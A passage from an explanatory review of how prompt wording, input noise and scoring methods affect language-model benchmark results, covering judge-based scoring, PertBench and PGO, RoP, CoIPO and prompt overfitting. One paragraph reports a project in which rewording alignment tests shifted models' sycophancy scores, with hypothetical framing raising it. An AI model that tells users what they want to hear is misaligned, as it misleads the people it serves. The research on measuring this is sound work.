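The improvement also appears in older models. For Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

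A judge that accepted every answer could produce the same stability, so Hua and colleagues checked theirs against human graders. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict, corrected for chance, was 0.92 out of 1 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students' agreement with one another was only slightly higher there, at 0.69.

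### How far the argument reaches

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues both replaced the scorer and let the model write an answer instead of reading one off its probabilities. A simple program that looked for the chosen letter in the written reply might also have removed most of the variation. The results on these three benchmarks are therefore strong evidence against log-likelihood scoring but little evidence about pattern matching.

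The objection applies to part of Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues scored the open models in this way, so some of the drop in scores they found from quotation marks may come from the scorer. The objection applies less to the commercial models, which replied with a letter and still lost several points to typos and spacing. Hua and colleagues didn't test typos or padding, and their rewordings resemble the kind of change that did least harm to most models in Brittlebench.

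Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers in three ways. Synonyms lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points on exact match, 3.4 on word overlap and 1.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Scoring by meaning therefore removed over half of the loss seen on exact match, but not all of it. The similarity measure may understate the real loss, because it gives some credit to wrong answers.

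*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a smaller effect of this kind in log-likelihood scoring, where results depend on how the answer options are phrased. Giving each option the score of its best paraphrase narrowed the gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC.

Whether a change of form counts as an error also depends on how the answer is used. A customer will understand "fifty years" as easily as "50 years". But the order may fail if the shop's software expects a number in that field, and a benchmark with a rigid scorer would have exposed the problem to the developer beforehand.

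### Steady averages and changing answers

Brittlebench split the variance because a steady average can hide answers that change from one wording to the next. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, had made the same point earlier and proposed a measure that works question by question. Let Y(p) be the score of the model's answer under prompt p. For one question with a set of prompts, their sensitivity score is

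S = average of |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| over all pairs of prompts.

They average S over the questions and treat a result below 0.1 as high robustness. When answers are either right or wrong, this average is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts will give different results on the same question.

Hua and colleagues' human grades let us estimate that chance without an automatic scorer. All twelve templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions overall, with 88% on SimpleQA, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. On MATH, nearly a third of the questions changed result under at least one template, even though average accuracy and rankings were very steady.

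Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of robustness, and for any one change of template this is fair. They also report Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among the templates beyond chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of template pairs that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. With only two possible results, C is at least one half, so the share of pairs that disagree is at most (1 − κ)/2. Overall κ was 0.81, which puts disagreement at 9% or less, just inside the limit that Zhuo and colleagues set. On GPQA κ was 0.67, and disagreement could be as high as 16%. A larger set of templates gives each question more chances to change, and this is why the twelve together look so much less stable than any two of them.

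The same κ values convert into the brittleness score from Brittlebench, which is the share of variance that comes from wording. With n templates, brittleness equals (1 − κ)(n − 1)/n. This gives between 19% and 30% on the six benchmarks, whereas Romanou and colleagues found roughly half for most open models and somewhat over a quarter for commercial ones. The gap reflects milder prompt changes and different models as well as better scoring. But about a fifth of the variance remains even when people grade the answers. Some of this is chance variation between runs, which neither study measured.

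Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found larger changes when they reworded the questions themselves. They gave 13 models questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, let the models answer freely, and treated different forms of a number, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same. Accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of the questions, the result under the original wording differed from the most common result across the rewordings. Up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting results. For example, taking the most common result raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA by half a point but changed the result for 16% of the questions.

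These figures include changes other than right answers turning wrong. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues counted declining to answer as a separate result. GPT-3.5 got only 9% of the SimpleQA questions right, so many of the conflicts there must be between a wrong answer and no answer, which most users would consider a smaller problem.

Some rewordings may also have changed the question. Two automatic filters checked that each paraphrase asked for the same thing, and human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs put the agreement at 92 to 98%. A few per cent of faulty paraphrases could account for much of the average drop in accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.9% to an average of 89.6% across the wordings, but it was 93.5% when only the model's most common answer to each question was scored. One would expect this pattern if an occasional wording failed while the rest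 worked.

Other results are more extreme but weaker as evidence. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested mostly older models on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. Accuracy varied by less than about half a point between prompts, but the answers to more than half of the questions changed. The models were right less than a third of the time, so many of their answers were probably guesses, and the scoring relied on probabilities in the way Hua and colleagues criticise. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) similarly found that paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models that read pathology slides, but changed 8 to 23% of their answers.

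Hua and colleagues have established that common scoring methods can greatly exaggerate how much a template affects average accuracy and rankings, which matters most to someone comparing models on a leaderboard. Their critics have established that individual answers still change under better scoring, although the highest reported rates of change probably include the effects of faulty paraphrases, guesses and noise. These changes can affect a customer who asks the shop's assistant one question, even if the assistant's average accuracy is steady.

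### How steady the judge is

Replacing a rigid scorer with a language model adds another system that may itself be sensitive to prompts. Hua and colleagues' own data show a small sign of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 when the same model judged its answers, but only 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this directly with 25 judges and 880 items. They gave each judge the same item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated each instruction unchanged and subtracted the disagreement that repetition alone produced. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on factual statements and by 18.1 when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. On two tasks where judges chose between texts,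 agreement fell by 3.4 and 4.5 points, too little to pass the researchers' threshold once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

This does not overturn Hua and colleagues' result, because their judge had the easier job of comparing replies against a reference answer, and its instruction stayed the same while the templates varied. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to assess truth or coherence without one. Their instability matters more for open-ended tasks, where no reference answer exists. Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies to reworded open-ended requests and found that models were steady on simple requests but less so on complex ones. Some of that difference may come from the judge.

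### Questions without one right answer

Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers can only check whether a model gives the same answer to each paraphrase. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used a language model to write 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, and put them to five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". This leaves almost no room for the scorer to misread an answer because of its wording, so Hua and colleagues' explanation can't account for the changes in answers between paraphrases.

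On average, about 90% of a model's replies matched its most common reply to the same question. This figure can overstate robustness, because a model that answers "Yes" to nearly everything will score well even if the question has little effect on its answers. If a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time, two of its replies will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 87.5% gives a chance-corrected score of only 0.31. The actual corrected scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

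Some of the paraphrases differ enough in meaning to justify a different answer. One question asks whether higher education should be free for students. Its supposed equivalent asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", which a supporter of grants or cheap loans could accept while rejecting free tuition. Only one person checked the paraphrases. The study therefore shows that models sometimes change their answers between similar opinion questions, but it doesn't measure how often they contradict themselves on the same one.

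In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared opinion questions with factual ones. They tested models from four open families and converted the replies to standard labels before comparing them. Their consistency score, the share of replies that match the most common reply to a question, averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinion questions.

Much of the instability came from shuffling the answer options, where consistency was 0.485 on factual questions and 0.328 on opinions. These figures look too low, because a model's consistency can't be lower than its accuracy, and small models from the same four families scored 83 to 90% on ARC-Challenge in Hua and colleagues' tests. The scoring program may have compared the letters that models chose instead of the options those letters stood for, which would count a model as changing its answer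 when it hadn't. Without the shuffled versions, consistency averages about 0.91 for facts and 0.86 for opinions. Paraphrasing the instruction gave 0.938 for facts and 0.888 for opinions, and with synonyms swapped in, the two scored almost the same. Opinions seem less stable than facts, but only by a few points.

Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves honestly and safely, often ask open questions like these. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team reworded such tests in 26 ways, ran them on 14 models, and used LLM judges to score honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The results were very noisy, and scores were not reliably steadier for more capable models or milder rewordings. On the sycophancy test, though, nearly every model's score varied more across rewordings than across repeats of the original prompt.

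The most consistent effect was that presenting a request as hypothetical raised sycophancy, especially in weaker models. But a hypothetical request is arguably a different request, so this may not be brittleness. The team also used only two or three starting prompts for each test, too few to tell whether the effects would hold for other prompts. The results are a reason to repeat alignment tests under several wordings, but they give no usable estimate of how much a typical safety score would change.

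## Automatically optimised prompts given noisy inputs: the PertBench study

People wrote or lightly edited almost all the prompts in the experiments so far. Prompts written by a search program may have a weakness of their own, because the search usually scores them on clean benchmark text, while users send typos, dropped words and odd phrasing. Such a search would rate two prompts equally if they tied on clean text, even if one lost ten points on messy text.

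*Robustness-aware Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a noisy test set called PertBench to measure this problem, and a search method called PGO to reduce it. (The first version, from December 2024, calls the method BATprompt.) Much of the very poor classification performance it reports for an ordinary optimiser probably has little to do with noise.

### How PertBench makes its noise

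PertBench changes the input x and leaves the instruction p alone. It uses nine kinds of change.

| Level | Changes |
|---|---|
| Character | Typos, altered letters, extra characters |
| Word | Synonyms, deletion of unimportant words, added neutral words |
| Sentence | A meaningless handle like a username, paraphrase, new sentence structure |

Shi and colleagues sort these into surface noise (the three character changes and the handle) and rewording (the other five). They apply them to six classification datasets, covering sentiment, news topics and question types, and to one dataset each for simplifying and summarising text. Each dataset has 200 test texts.

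The researchers tried every change on every task with hand-written prompts and kept only those that lowered scores. This left seven for classification, seven for summarisation and six for simplification. PertBench is therefore a harsher test than a random sample of user errors. The selection also puts hand-written prompts at a slight disadvantage, because the changes were chosen for lowering their scores.

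Some of the rejected changes raised scores. Typos raised a hand-written simplification prompt's score from 38.1 to 47.6 on SARI, which compares the words a model adds, keeps and deletes with those in human simplifications. The score may have risen because SARI counts typo corrections as useful edits, even though they don't simplify the text.

A language model writes the noisy versions, with instructions to make one kind of change, keep the meaning, and make a model do badly at the task. The noise therefore falls between random error and deliberate attack. The noisy versions didn't always keep the meaning. One prompt that PGO produced for customer reviews includes a warning about added negative adjectives and synonyms that convey "different meanings", and a review with new negative adjectives may well need a different label.

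### How PGO searches for a prompt

PGO borrows from adversarial training, in which developers attack a neural network during training so that it learns to resist. Adversarial training normally changes the network's weights, but PGO changes only the prompt. It starts from a hand-written prompt and runs five rounds, each with an attack phase (steps 1 and 2) and an optimisation phase (steps 3 to 5):

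1. Pick a few clean texts at random, five for surface noise or three for rewording.
2. Have GPT-3.5 write noisy versions of them. Keep the version that lowers the score most, provided it stays close enough to the original.
3. Show the model the clean and noisy versions together, and have it describe the differences in words.
4. Give it the current prompt and this description, and ask for a prompt that copes better. Paraphrase the result to get more candidates.
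5. Score the candidates on noisy texts, and carry the best one into the next round.

In the attack phase PGO stacks surface changes on one text, so "I like apple" becomes "I lide apple" and then "I lide apple.@jjs". It applies rewordings separately, because one can undo or distort another. The score in step 5 is

score(p) = E[ r(x′₁, y; p) + r(x′₂, y; p) + … + r(x′ₙ, y; p) ],

where x′ᵢ is the text with the i-th kind of noise, y is the right answer and r is the score for one answer. An ordinary optimiser has the single term r(x, y; p) for the clean text. The most expensive PGO run used about 1.0 million tokens, compared with at least 4.2 million for EvoPrompt, the optimiser that evolves a population of prompts, on a simpler task. A sixth round made the prompts worse.

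### Scores under noise

The table gives GPT-3.5's scores, averaged over the kinds of noise. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, on a scale up to 100.

| Prompt | Classification (accuracy) | Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Simplification (SARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 72.9 | 15.0 | 36.5 |
| EvoPrompt | 50.4 | 17.3 | 46.2 |
| Search on noisy examples | 72.2 | 11.8 | 44.4 |
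| PGO without the attack phase | 70.7 | 18.2 | 45.7 |
| PGO | 74.3 | 21.2 | 47.5 |

The revised paper lists PGO's classification average as 73.2, but that is its score for rewording alone. The scores in its columns average 74.3, which is 1.4 points above hand-written prompts. That lead equals about 17 of the 1,200 test texts and could be chance. PGO's lead in summarisation is much larger, at 6.2 points over the hand-written prompt and 3.9 over EvoPrompt.

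EvoPrompt's classification average is low mainly because of two datasets. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types, its prompt scored 1.5%. The prompt never lists the six labels, and asks for answers that non-native English speakers can understand. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, EvoPrompt scored about 10%, half of what random guessing would get if the grades were equally common. That prompt tells the model to have a friend evaluate a film. Without these two datasets, the gap narrows, with EvoPrompt averaging about 72% and hand-written prompts about 86%. On the two writing tasks, EvoPrompt did better than the hand-written prompts.

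The third row of the table shows the results of an obvious remedy, giving an ordinary search the noisy texts as training examples. The resulting prompts scored below the hand-written ones on classification and summarisation. Shi and colleagues think the noise was too varied for the model to work out what to correct. They also observe that without explicit guidance the search left the original classification prompts almost unchanged. PGO supplies that guidance in step 3 by comparing each noisy text with its clean original, which an ordinary search is not given.

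At least one of the prompts printed in the PertBench study can't be the one that Shi and colleagues tested. The prompt listed for search on noisy news articles asks for positive or negative sentiment, yet its reported score is 86% at sorting the articles by topic. For summarisation, the search on noisy examples ended with "How can you summarize that with better performance?", as if the optimiser had copied the wording of its own assignment into the prompt. PGO without its attack phase ended with a question about how to enhance the performance of the summary task, which doesn't ask for a summary. It still outscored EvoPrompt, so either ROUGE-1 is a poor measure at this level or the printed prompts are not always the ones tested.

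### Did noise cause the difference?

Showing that optimised prompts are more brittle than hand-written ones requires comparing each prompt's noisy score with its own clean score. A prompt that scores 50% on noisy text and 51% on clean text is poor but robust. Shi and colleagues give most of their clean scores only as bar charts. PGO's prompts do best on some of the clean classification sets and are well ahead on clean summarisation, so their lead in summarisation is not specific to noise. The winning summarisation prompt does not mention errors. It asks the model to identify the main idea or central theme, which is a better request for a short summary than the hand-written prompt, which asks how the model would rephrase the text in a few words.

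PGO's classification prompts address noise, for example with an instruction to judge sentiment despite spelling mistakes. But they also contain errors and irrelevant details left over from the search. One news prompt includes an instruction to choose "Other" for articles with nonsensical words, although "Other" is not one of the four labels. Another mentions the American football coach Tommy Tuberville, presumably because he appeared in a training example.

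An appendix table for GPT-4o mini has columns headed with and without perturbation, but the headings are probably wrong. PGO's "without" scores match those printed elsewhere for surface noise, so the table probably compares two kinds of noise rather than clean and noisy inputs. On customer reviews, the hand-written prompt falls from 86.3% to 83.0% and EvoPrompt's from 84.5% to 82.6%, which would make EvoPrompt's prompt more robust if the headings were right. EvoPrompt's review prompt nearly matched the hand-written one on GPT-4o mini, although it had scored over 20 points lower on GPT-3.5. On the older Llama 2 7B, EvoPrompt's prompts averaged about 5 points more than the main hand-written set across all six classification datasets.

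PertBench gives a few clean scores as numbers, in a list of changes that happened to help. On clean text, two hand-written prompts seem to have averaged 78.3% on news articles and 36.0% on the five grades of sentiment. Under PertBench's noise they average 74 to 76% and 32 to 34%, a loss of roughly 2 to 4 points. If noise lowers the scores of hand-written prompts so little, it is unlikely to explain most of a 22-point gap. A prompt that omits the labels would also fail on clean text. PertBench shows that an optimiser can produce a bad prompt and that PGO avoided the worst of these failures, but not that optimisation makes prompts more sensitive to noise.

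### Later tests of optimised prompts

The models tested in PertBench are now very old, and nobody appears to have published scores on it for recent ones. The closest substitute is *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which tested two other optimisers, APE and PromptAgent, on arithmetic questions with five kinds of noise. Over six datasets, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.6% under noise with a plain prompt, 74.7% with APE's prompts and 71.1% with PromptAgent's. These results give no sign that optimised prompts in general do much worse than simple ones under noise.

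Mu and colleagues also ran three newer models on one of the datasets, AQUA, whose test set has 254 multiple-choice questions. The scores below are percentages for the plain prompt.

| Model | Clean | Letter errors | Look-alike symbols | Swapped words | Homophones | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0 | 57.9 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 79.1 | 71.7 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 70.9 |
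| o1-mini | 83.5 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 80.7 |

GPT-3.5 lost between 14 and 22 points, while the three newer models lost on average only 1 to 2 points to the first four kinds of noise and 5 to irrelevant facts. With so few questions, differences of two or three points mean little, and o1-mini gained four points from look-alike symbols. But APE's prompts sometimes failed badly on these newer models. When the questions contained homophones, o1-mini scored 42.5% with APE's prompt and 82.3% with the plain one. The APE prompt in the appendix only asks the model to solve word problems with deliberate spelling errors and choose an answer, so the low score may come from how the scoring program extracted the answers.

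Rewording the optimised prompt itself seems to matter less on newer models too. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected all the prompts that three optimisers tried during their searches and ran every question with many of them. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy across prompts was 45.8% ± 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 77.2% ± 1.6 points for Qwen3 8B. They also measured how much the answers to each question varied, on a scale where 0 means every prompt gave the same answer. The figure fell from 0.475 for Llama 2 7B to 0.366 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.097 for Qwen3 8B. Part of the fall comes from higher accuracy, since wrong answers to a question vary more than right ones.

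Researchers still disagree about whether automated search makes prompts more fragile. *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) says that small paraphrases of prompts found this way often cause large swings in performance. It proposes a search that judges a prompt by a whole neighbourhood of similar wordings instead of one exact text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that prompts with higher average performance varied less. They attribute this stability to specialist terms and explicit instructions, and EvoPrompt's TREC prompt had few such instructions. Both findings can be true, because a search that keeps the best score at one exact wording may pick a lucky phrasing, which a search that improves the average over many wordings probably won't do. Scores near 100% also have less room to vary, which would produce some of the pattern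 Xie and colleagues found.

### Correct the input, change the prompt or train the model

A developer who expects messy text can clean it before the model answers, look for a prompt that works despite the errors, or train the model to handle them. Mu and colleagues take the first approach with a method called Robustness of Prompting (RoP). GPT-4o makes noisy copies of some training questions, and APE uses the pairs of noisy and clean questions to write an instruction for correcting noisy text. For letter errors, the instruction is to correct the spelling while preserving the meaning and the answer choices. The model uses this instruction to rewrite each incoming question, then answers the corrected version using a second instruction written by APE.

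RoP raised GPT-3.5's average score under noise on the six arithmetic datasets from 72.6% to 80.1%, compared with 84.3% for the plain prompt on clean questions. Mu and colleagues give no clean score for RoP, so some of the gain may come from better prompting in general. On MultiArith, RoP scored 95.0% with letter errors, higher than the plain prompt's 90.5% on clean text.

Mu and colleagues also tested the parts of RoP separately, using letter errors and homophones on three datasets. The plain prompt averaged 70.5% accuracy, correction alone 74.9%, the second instruction alone 71.2%, and both together 77.0%. Asking the model to correct the question and answer it in one reply gave only 69.2%, so correction apparently has to be a separate step. An ordinary spellchecker was less reliable. On one set of simple equations with letter errors, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, whereas RoP raised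 it to 95.3%.

RoP used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. Much of this came from writing the instructions, which was done once and spread over only 254 questions. Leaving that out, a question with letter errors used about 795 tokens instead of 628. A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote a separate correction instruction for each kind of noise, but in a real product nobody knows in advance which kind the next message will contain. The instruction for irrelevant facts tells the model to remove extraneous details, which could do harm if a customer's message contained none.

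PGO avoids the extra step at answering time, but its benefit on classification was small. Training requires access to the weights and can do more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, propose a training method called CoIPO. For each example they take a noisy prompt, its clean version, and a clean prompt for some other task, and add the correct answer to each. Let q be the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens at a given position in the answer. The method minimises

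L = Σ KL( q_noisy ‖ q_clean ) − Σ KL( q_noisy ‖ q_other ),

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the sums run over the positions in the answer. Training therefore makes the model treat a noisy prompt like its clean version and unlike a prompt for another task. The noise here is in the instruction (a misspelt "classify", say), so the results are about robustness to changes in p, whereas RoP and PGO deal with changes in x.

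| Repair | Model and test | Untreated, clean | Untreated, noisy | Repaired, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoP (Mu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, six arithmetic sets | 84.3 | 72.6 | 80.1 |
| RoP | GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, AQUA | 82.8 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| PGO (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, six classification sets | Not given as a number | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| CoIPO (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, five classification sets | 75.3 | 71.5 | 83.3 |
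| CoIPO | Qwen2.5 72B, same sets | 84.2 | 79.5 | 84.9 |

The rows use different tests, so the table doesn't show which of the three repairs works best. CoIPO raised the 7B model's accuracy under noise by nearly 12 points, but most of that gain came from better general performance, since accuracy on clean prompts rose by 8.6 points. The loss from noise shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5, while ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts cut it to 1.4. On the 72B model, ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.0% under noise, less than a point below CoIPO.

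Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, give more reason to doubt the value of specialised training methods. They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates, and tested them on types of task not included in the training. They did not test CoIPO, but they tested CoIN, the earlier method that Yang and colleagues used as their main comparison, and PPCL, which penalises a model for giving different probabilities under two wordings. Both often failed to beat a simple schedule that uses many templates but only one in each batch (the group of examples used for a single update to the weights). On Llama 3.2 1B, this schedule raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer.

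Mixing the templates of one example in the same batch worked less well. The updates from different templates had conflicting signs on 57 to 64% of the weights, so they partly cancelled out. CoIN taught models to group equivalent prompts when the answer was attached, but the effect nearly vanished without the answer. CoIPO also applies its penalty at the answer, and Yang and colleagues tested it mainly on the kinds of task used in its training, so it may have the same weakness. Under every method that Sadrieh and Štefánik tried, the gap between the best and worst template remained at 40 to 57% of performance. This gap is much larger than the losses in the table because their templates differ by much more than a typo.

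A fair ranking of the repairs would require running them all on the same test. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, testing four robustness methods on 52 tasks and eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some of the methods retrain the model and others work through the prompt, and the paper checks whether each still works when the data changes. But it tests only changes in phrasing and format, such as different separators, so a developer can't use the comparison to decide whether to correct users' spelling or retrain the model.

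### What happens to noise during reasoning

Wang and colleagues also tried to prove how far input noise can spread when a model reasons step by step. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation in which each state h depends on the previous state and on the input x, so that hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x). They assume that f never reacts too sharply to changes in either one:

‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖.

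The constant γ limits how much of an error in one state passes to the next, and C limits how much each step picks up afresh from the noisy input. If noise moves the input by δ, the final state after K steps moves by at most

( Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) ) ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest change in the first state per unit of noise. When γ is below 1, the early error fades with each step. But the model consults the noisy question at every step, so the second term remains, and the bound approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ). If the answer stays the same as long as the final state moves by less than R, a long chain of reasoning is certain to tolerate noise only up to R(1 − γ)/C.

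Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish either of their conclusions, that more steps reduce the effect of noise and that no number of steps can remove it. The bound falls as the number of steps, K, increases only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). But in their set-up the reasoning starts from a blank state that is the same with or without noise, so the first step can move by at most C‖δ‖, and A can't exceed C. The bound therefore rises with K. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, it is 1.5 times the noise after one step, 1.75 after two and 2 in the limit. An upper bound also can't show that some effect always remains, because the real effect may be far below it.

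The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues told models to reason in exactly K steps, for K from 1 to 16. Answers varied less between prompts as K grew, until the variation levelled off. This suggests that longer reasoning makes models more robust up to a point, at least to changes in the instructions.

### Searched noise and random noise

How much harm irrelevant text does depends heavily on how it was chosen. The added facts in Mu and colleagues' test, such as the price of a clock, lowered the three newer models' scores by an average of 5 points, whereas the trivia that Agrawal and colleagues found by running GEPA backwards lowered GPT-5 Mini's score by 66. The models and questions differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that GEPA tested its candidates and kept the most harmful ones.

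Suppose one set of trivia in 200 breaks the answer format and lowers the score by 66 points, while the rest have no effect. A test with random trivia would find an average loss of a third of a point. A search that tried 500 sets at random would have a 92% chance of finding one that broke the format, and GEPA's search is better than random.

PGO's attack phase is much weaker than GEPA's search, since it makes only a few attempts at a known kind of noise and keeps the worst. A prompt that passes PertBench might therefore still fail against a search like GEPA's. RoP wouldn't help against the trivia either, because it corrects the user's question, and GEPA had put the trivia in the instructions.

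## Optimised prompts moved to new data and new models

A prompt can fail without a single typo if the data or the model has changed since the search. The optimiser scored its candidates on one set of examples, with one model answering, and never saw the new conditions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, measure the effect of new data as a generalisation gap. Let L(p; D) be the average loss of prompt p on dataset D, which for right-or-wrong answers is the share of errors. For new data D′, the gap is

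Δ(p; D′) = L(p; D′) − L(p; D_train).

By their definition, a prompt overfits when optimisation lowers its errors on the training data but widens this gap.

### How a prompt picks up narrow rules

Suppose the shop uses a model to sort messages into complaints and everything else, and optimises the prompt on messages about furniture. The model marks "the shelf is lighter than I expected" as a complaint, though the customer was pleased. The optimiser adds a rule that remarks about things being light are not complaints, and after a few rounds the prompt has a dozen rules like it. Then the shop starts selling electronics, and the model misses the complaint "the light on my router keeps flashing red". A broader rule, to mark a message as a complaint only if the customer reports a problem, would have handled both messages.

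| Prompt (invented figures) | Errors on furniture | Errors on electronics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| With narrow rules | 8% | 26% | 18 points |
| With a broad rule | 12% | 14% | 2 points |

A search that scores prompts only on furniture messages will pick the narrow rules. Testing on held-out furniture messages wouldn't reveal the problem, because those customers also write about light shelves.

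The definition can count a prompt as overfitted even when it does better than the starting prompt on both kinds of message. This would have happened if the narrow rules had cut the errors on electronics to 18%, because the gap would still have widened to 10 points. The shop would learn more by comparing the new prompt with the starting prompt on electronics.

Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, found an optimiser writing a rule of this kind. They gave the optimiser sums in base 8 without mentioning the base, and it wrote a prompt telling the model to add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both were below 50 and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the right answer for 5 + 6 (13 in base 8) and 75 + 7 (104), but it gives 32 for 10 + 20, which is 30 in base 8. With this rule the model got 37% of the test sums right, compared with 28% for an optimised prompt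 that did mention base 8. The false rule scored higher because the test sums resembled the training sums.

### Prompts tuned on one dataset and used on another

Li and colleagues had already looked for such failures in GPT-3.5, using prompts from the optimiser APE on 16 datasets. Moving prompts between datasets for logical inference or dialogue caused no large loss in performance, even though some of those datasets were built to make models fail. Other moves caused larger losses. The table shows the three moves on which they also tested a remedy called GPO. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last gives word overlap.

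| Move | Moved prompt | Tuned on the new data | Hand-written | GPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp to Flipkart reviews | 78.4 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| SocialIQA to OpenbookQA (common sense) | 71.2 | 80.1 | 60.0 | 78.7 |
| DROP, answers that are numbers to answers that are phrases | 20.1 | 63.1 | 37.1 | 27.7 |

The hand-written column helps show whether a moved prompt did harm or only helped less than it could have. On OpenbookQA, the moved prompt scored 11 points higher than the hand-written one, so the optimisation still helped. On DROP, it scored 17 points lower, presumably because a prompt tuned on numerical answers steers the model towards numbers.

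Moving prompts in the opposite direction could even help. The prompt tuned on phrases scored 57.7 on numbers, while the prompt tuned on numbers scored 51.9. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied training data produces a more general prompt. OpenbookQA is consistent with this, since its prompts also transferred well and it has the most varied wording of the three common-sense datasets.

GPO suits a developer who has new inputs but no correct answers for them. Several prompts label the new inputs, GPO keeps the labels that most of the prompts agree on, and APE then searches for a prompt using the old and new data together. GPO recovered most of the lost performance on OpenbookQA. On the DROP phrases, only 3.7% of the labels were right, and GPO helped little.

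### TextReg's attempt to keep rules general

Fu and colleagues attribute overfitting to prompts that grow longer and more specific at the same time. They combine the two in a measure of inefficiency,

I(p) = |p| × (1 − s),

where |p| is the prompt's length in tokens and s is the average share of inputs to which its rules are relevant. For a task of counting objects, "list each item before counting" is relevant to every input, while a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables is relevant to few. A 350-token prompt with an average relevance of 0.4 would score 210, and a 160-token prompt with a relevance of 0.8 would score 32.

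TextReg doesn't calculate this number, because nobody can measure relevance directly. It builds on TextGrad, an optimiser in which one model criticises the answers in words and rewrites the prompt accordingly. TextReg has a model sort each criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style. It keeps only the general rules, removes names and numbers from them, and records how often each rule comes up. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether the rules have become narrower. If either has happened, TextReg adds instructions to shorten or generalise the prompt in the next rewrite. If these conflict with a correction that the task needs, the correction takes priority.

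A filter against narrow patches might throw out a guardrail such as the shop's rule about refunds without an order number, because it is relevant to very few messages. Fu and colleagues tested reasoning puzzles, science questions and short writing tasks, none of which depends on an important but rarely relevant rule.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered the training questions, and GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the prompts. The searches used three-object puzzles about either the objects' order (logical deduction) or who holds what after a series of swaps (tracking). Four other small models then answered puzzles with five and seven objects using the prompts. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four models and, for the optimisers, over four searches.

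| Test | Plain "think step by step" | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal budget | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

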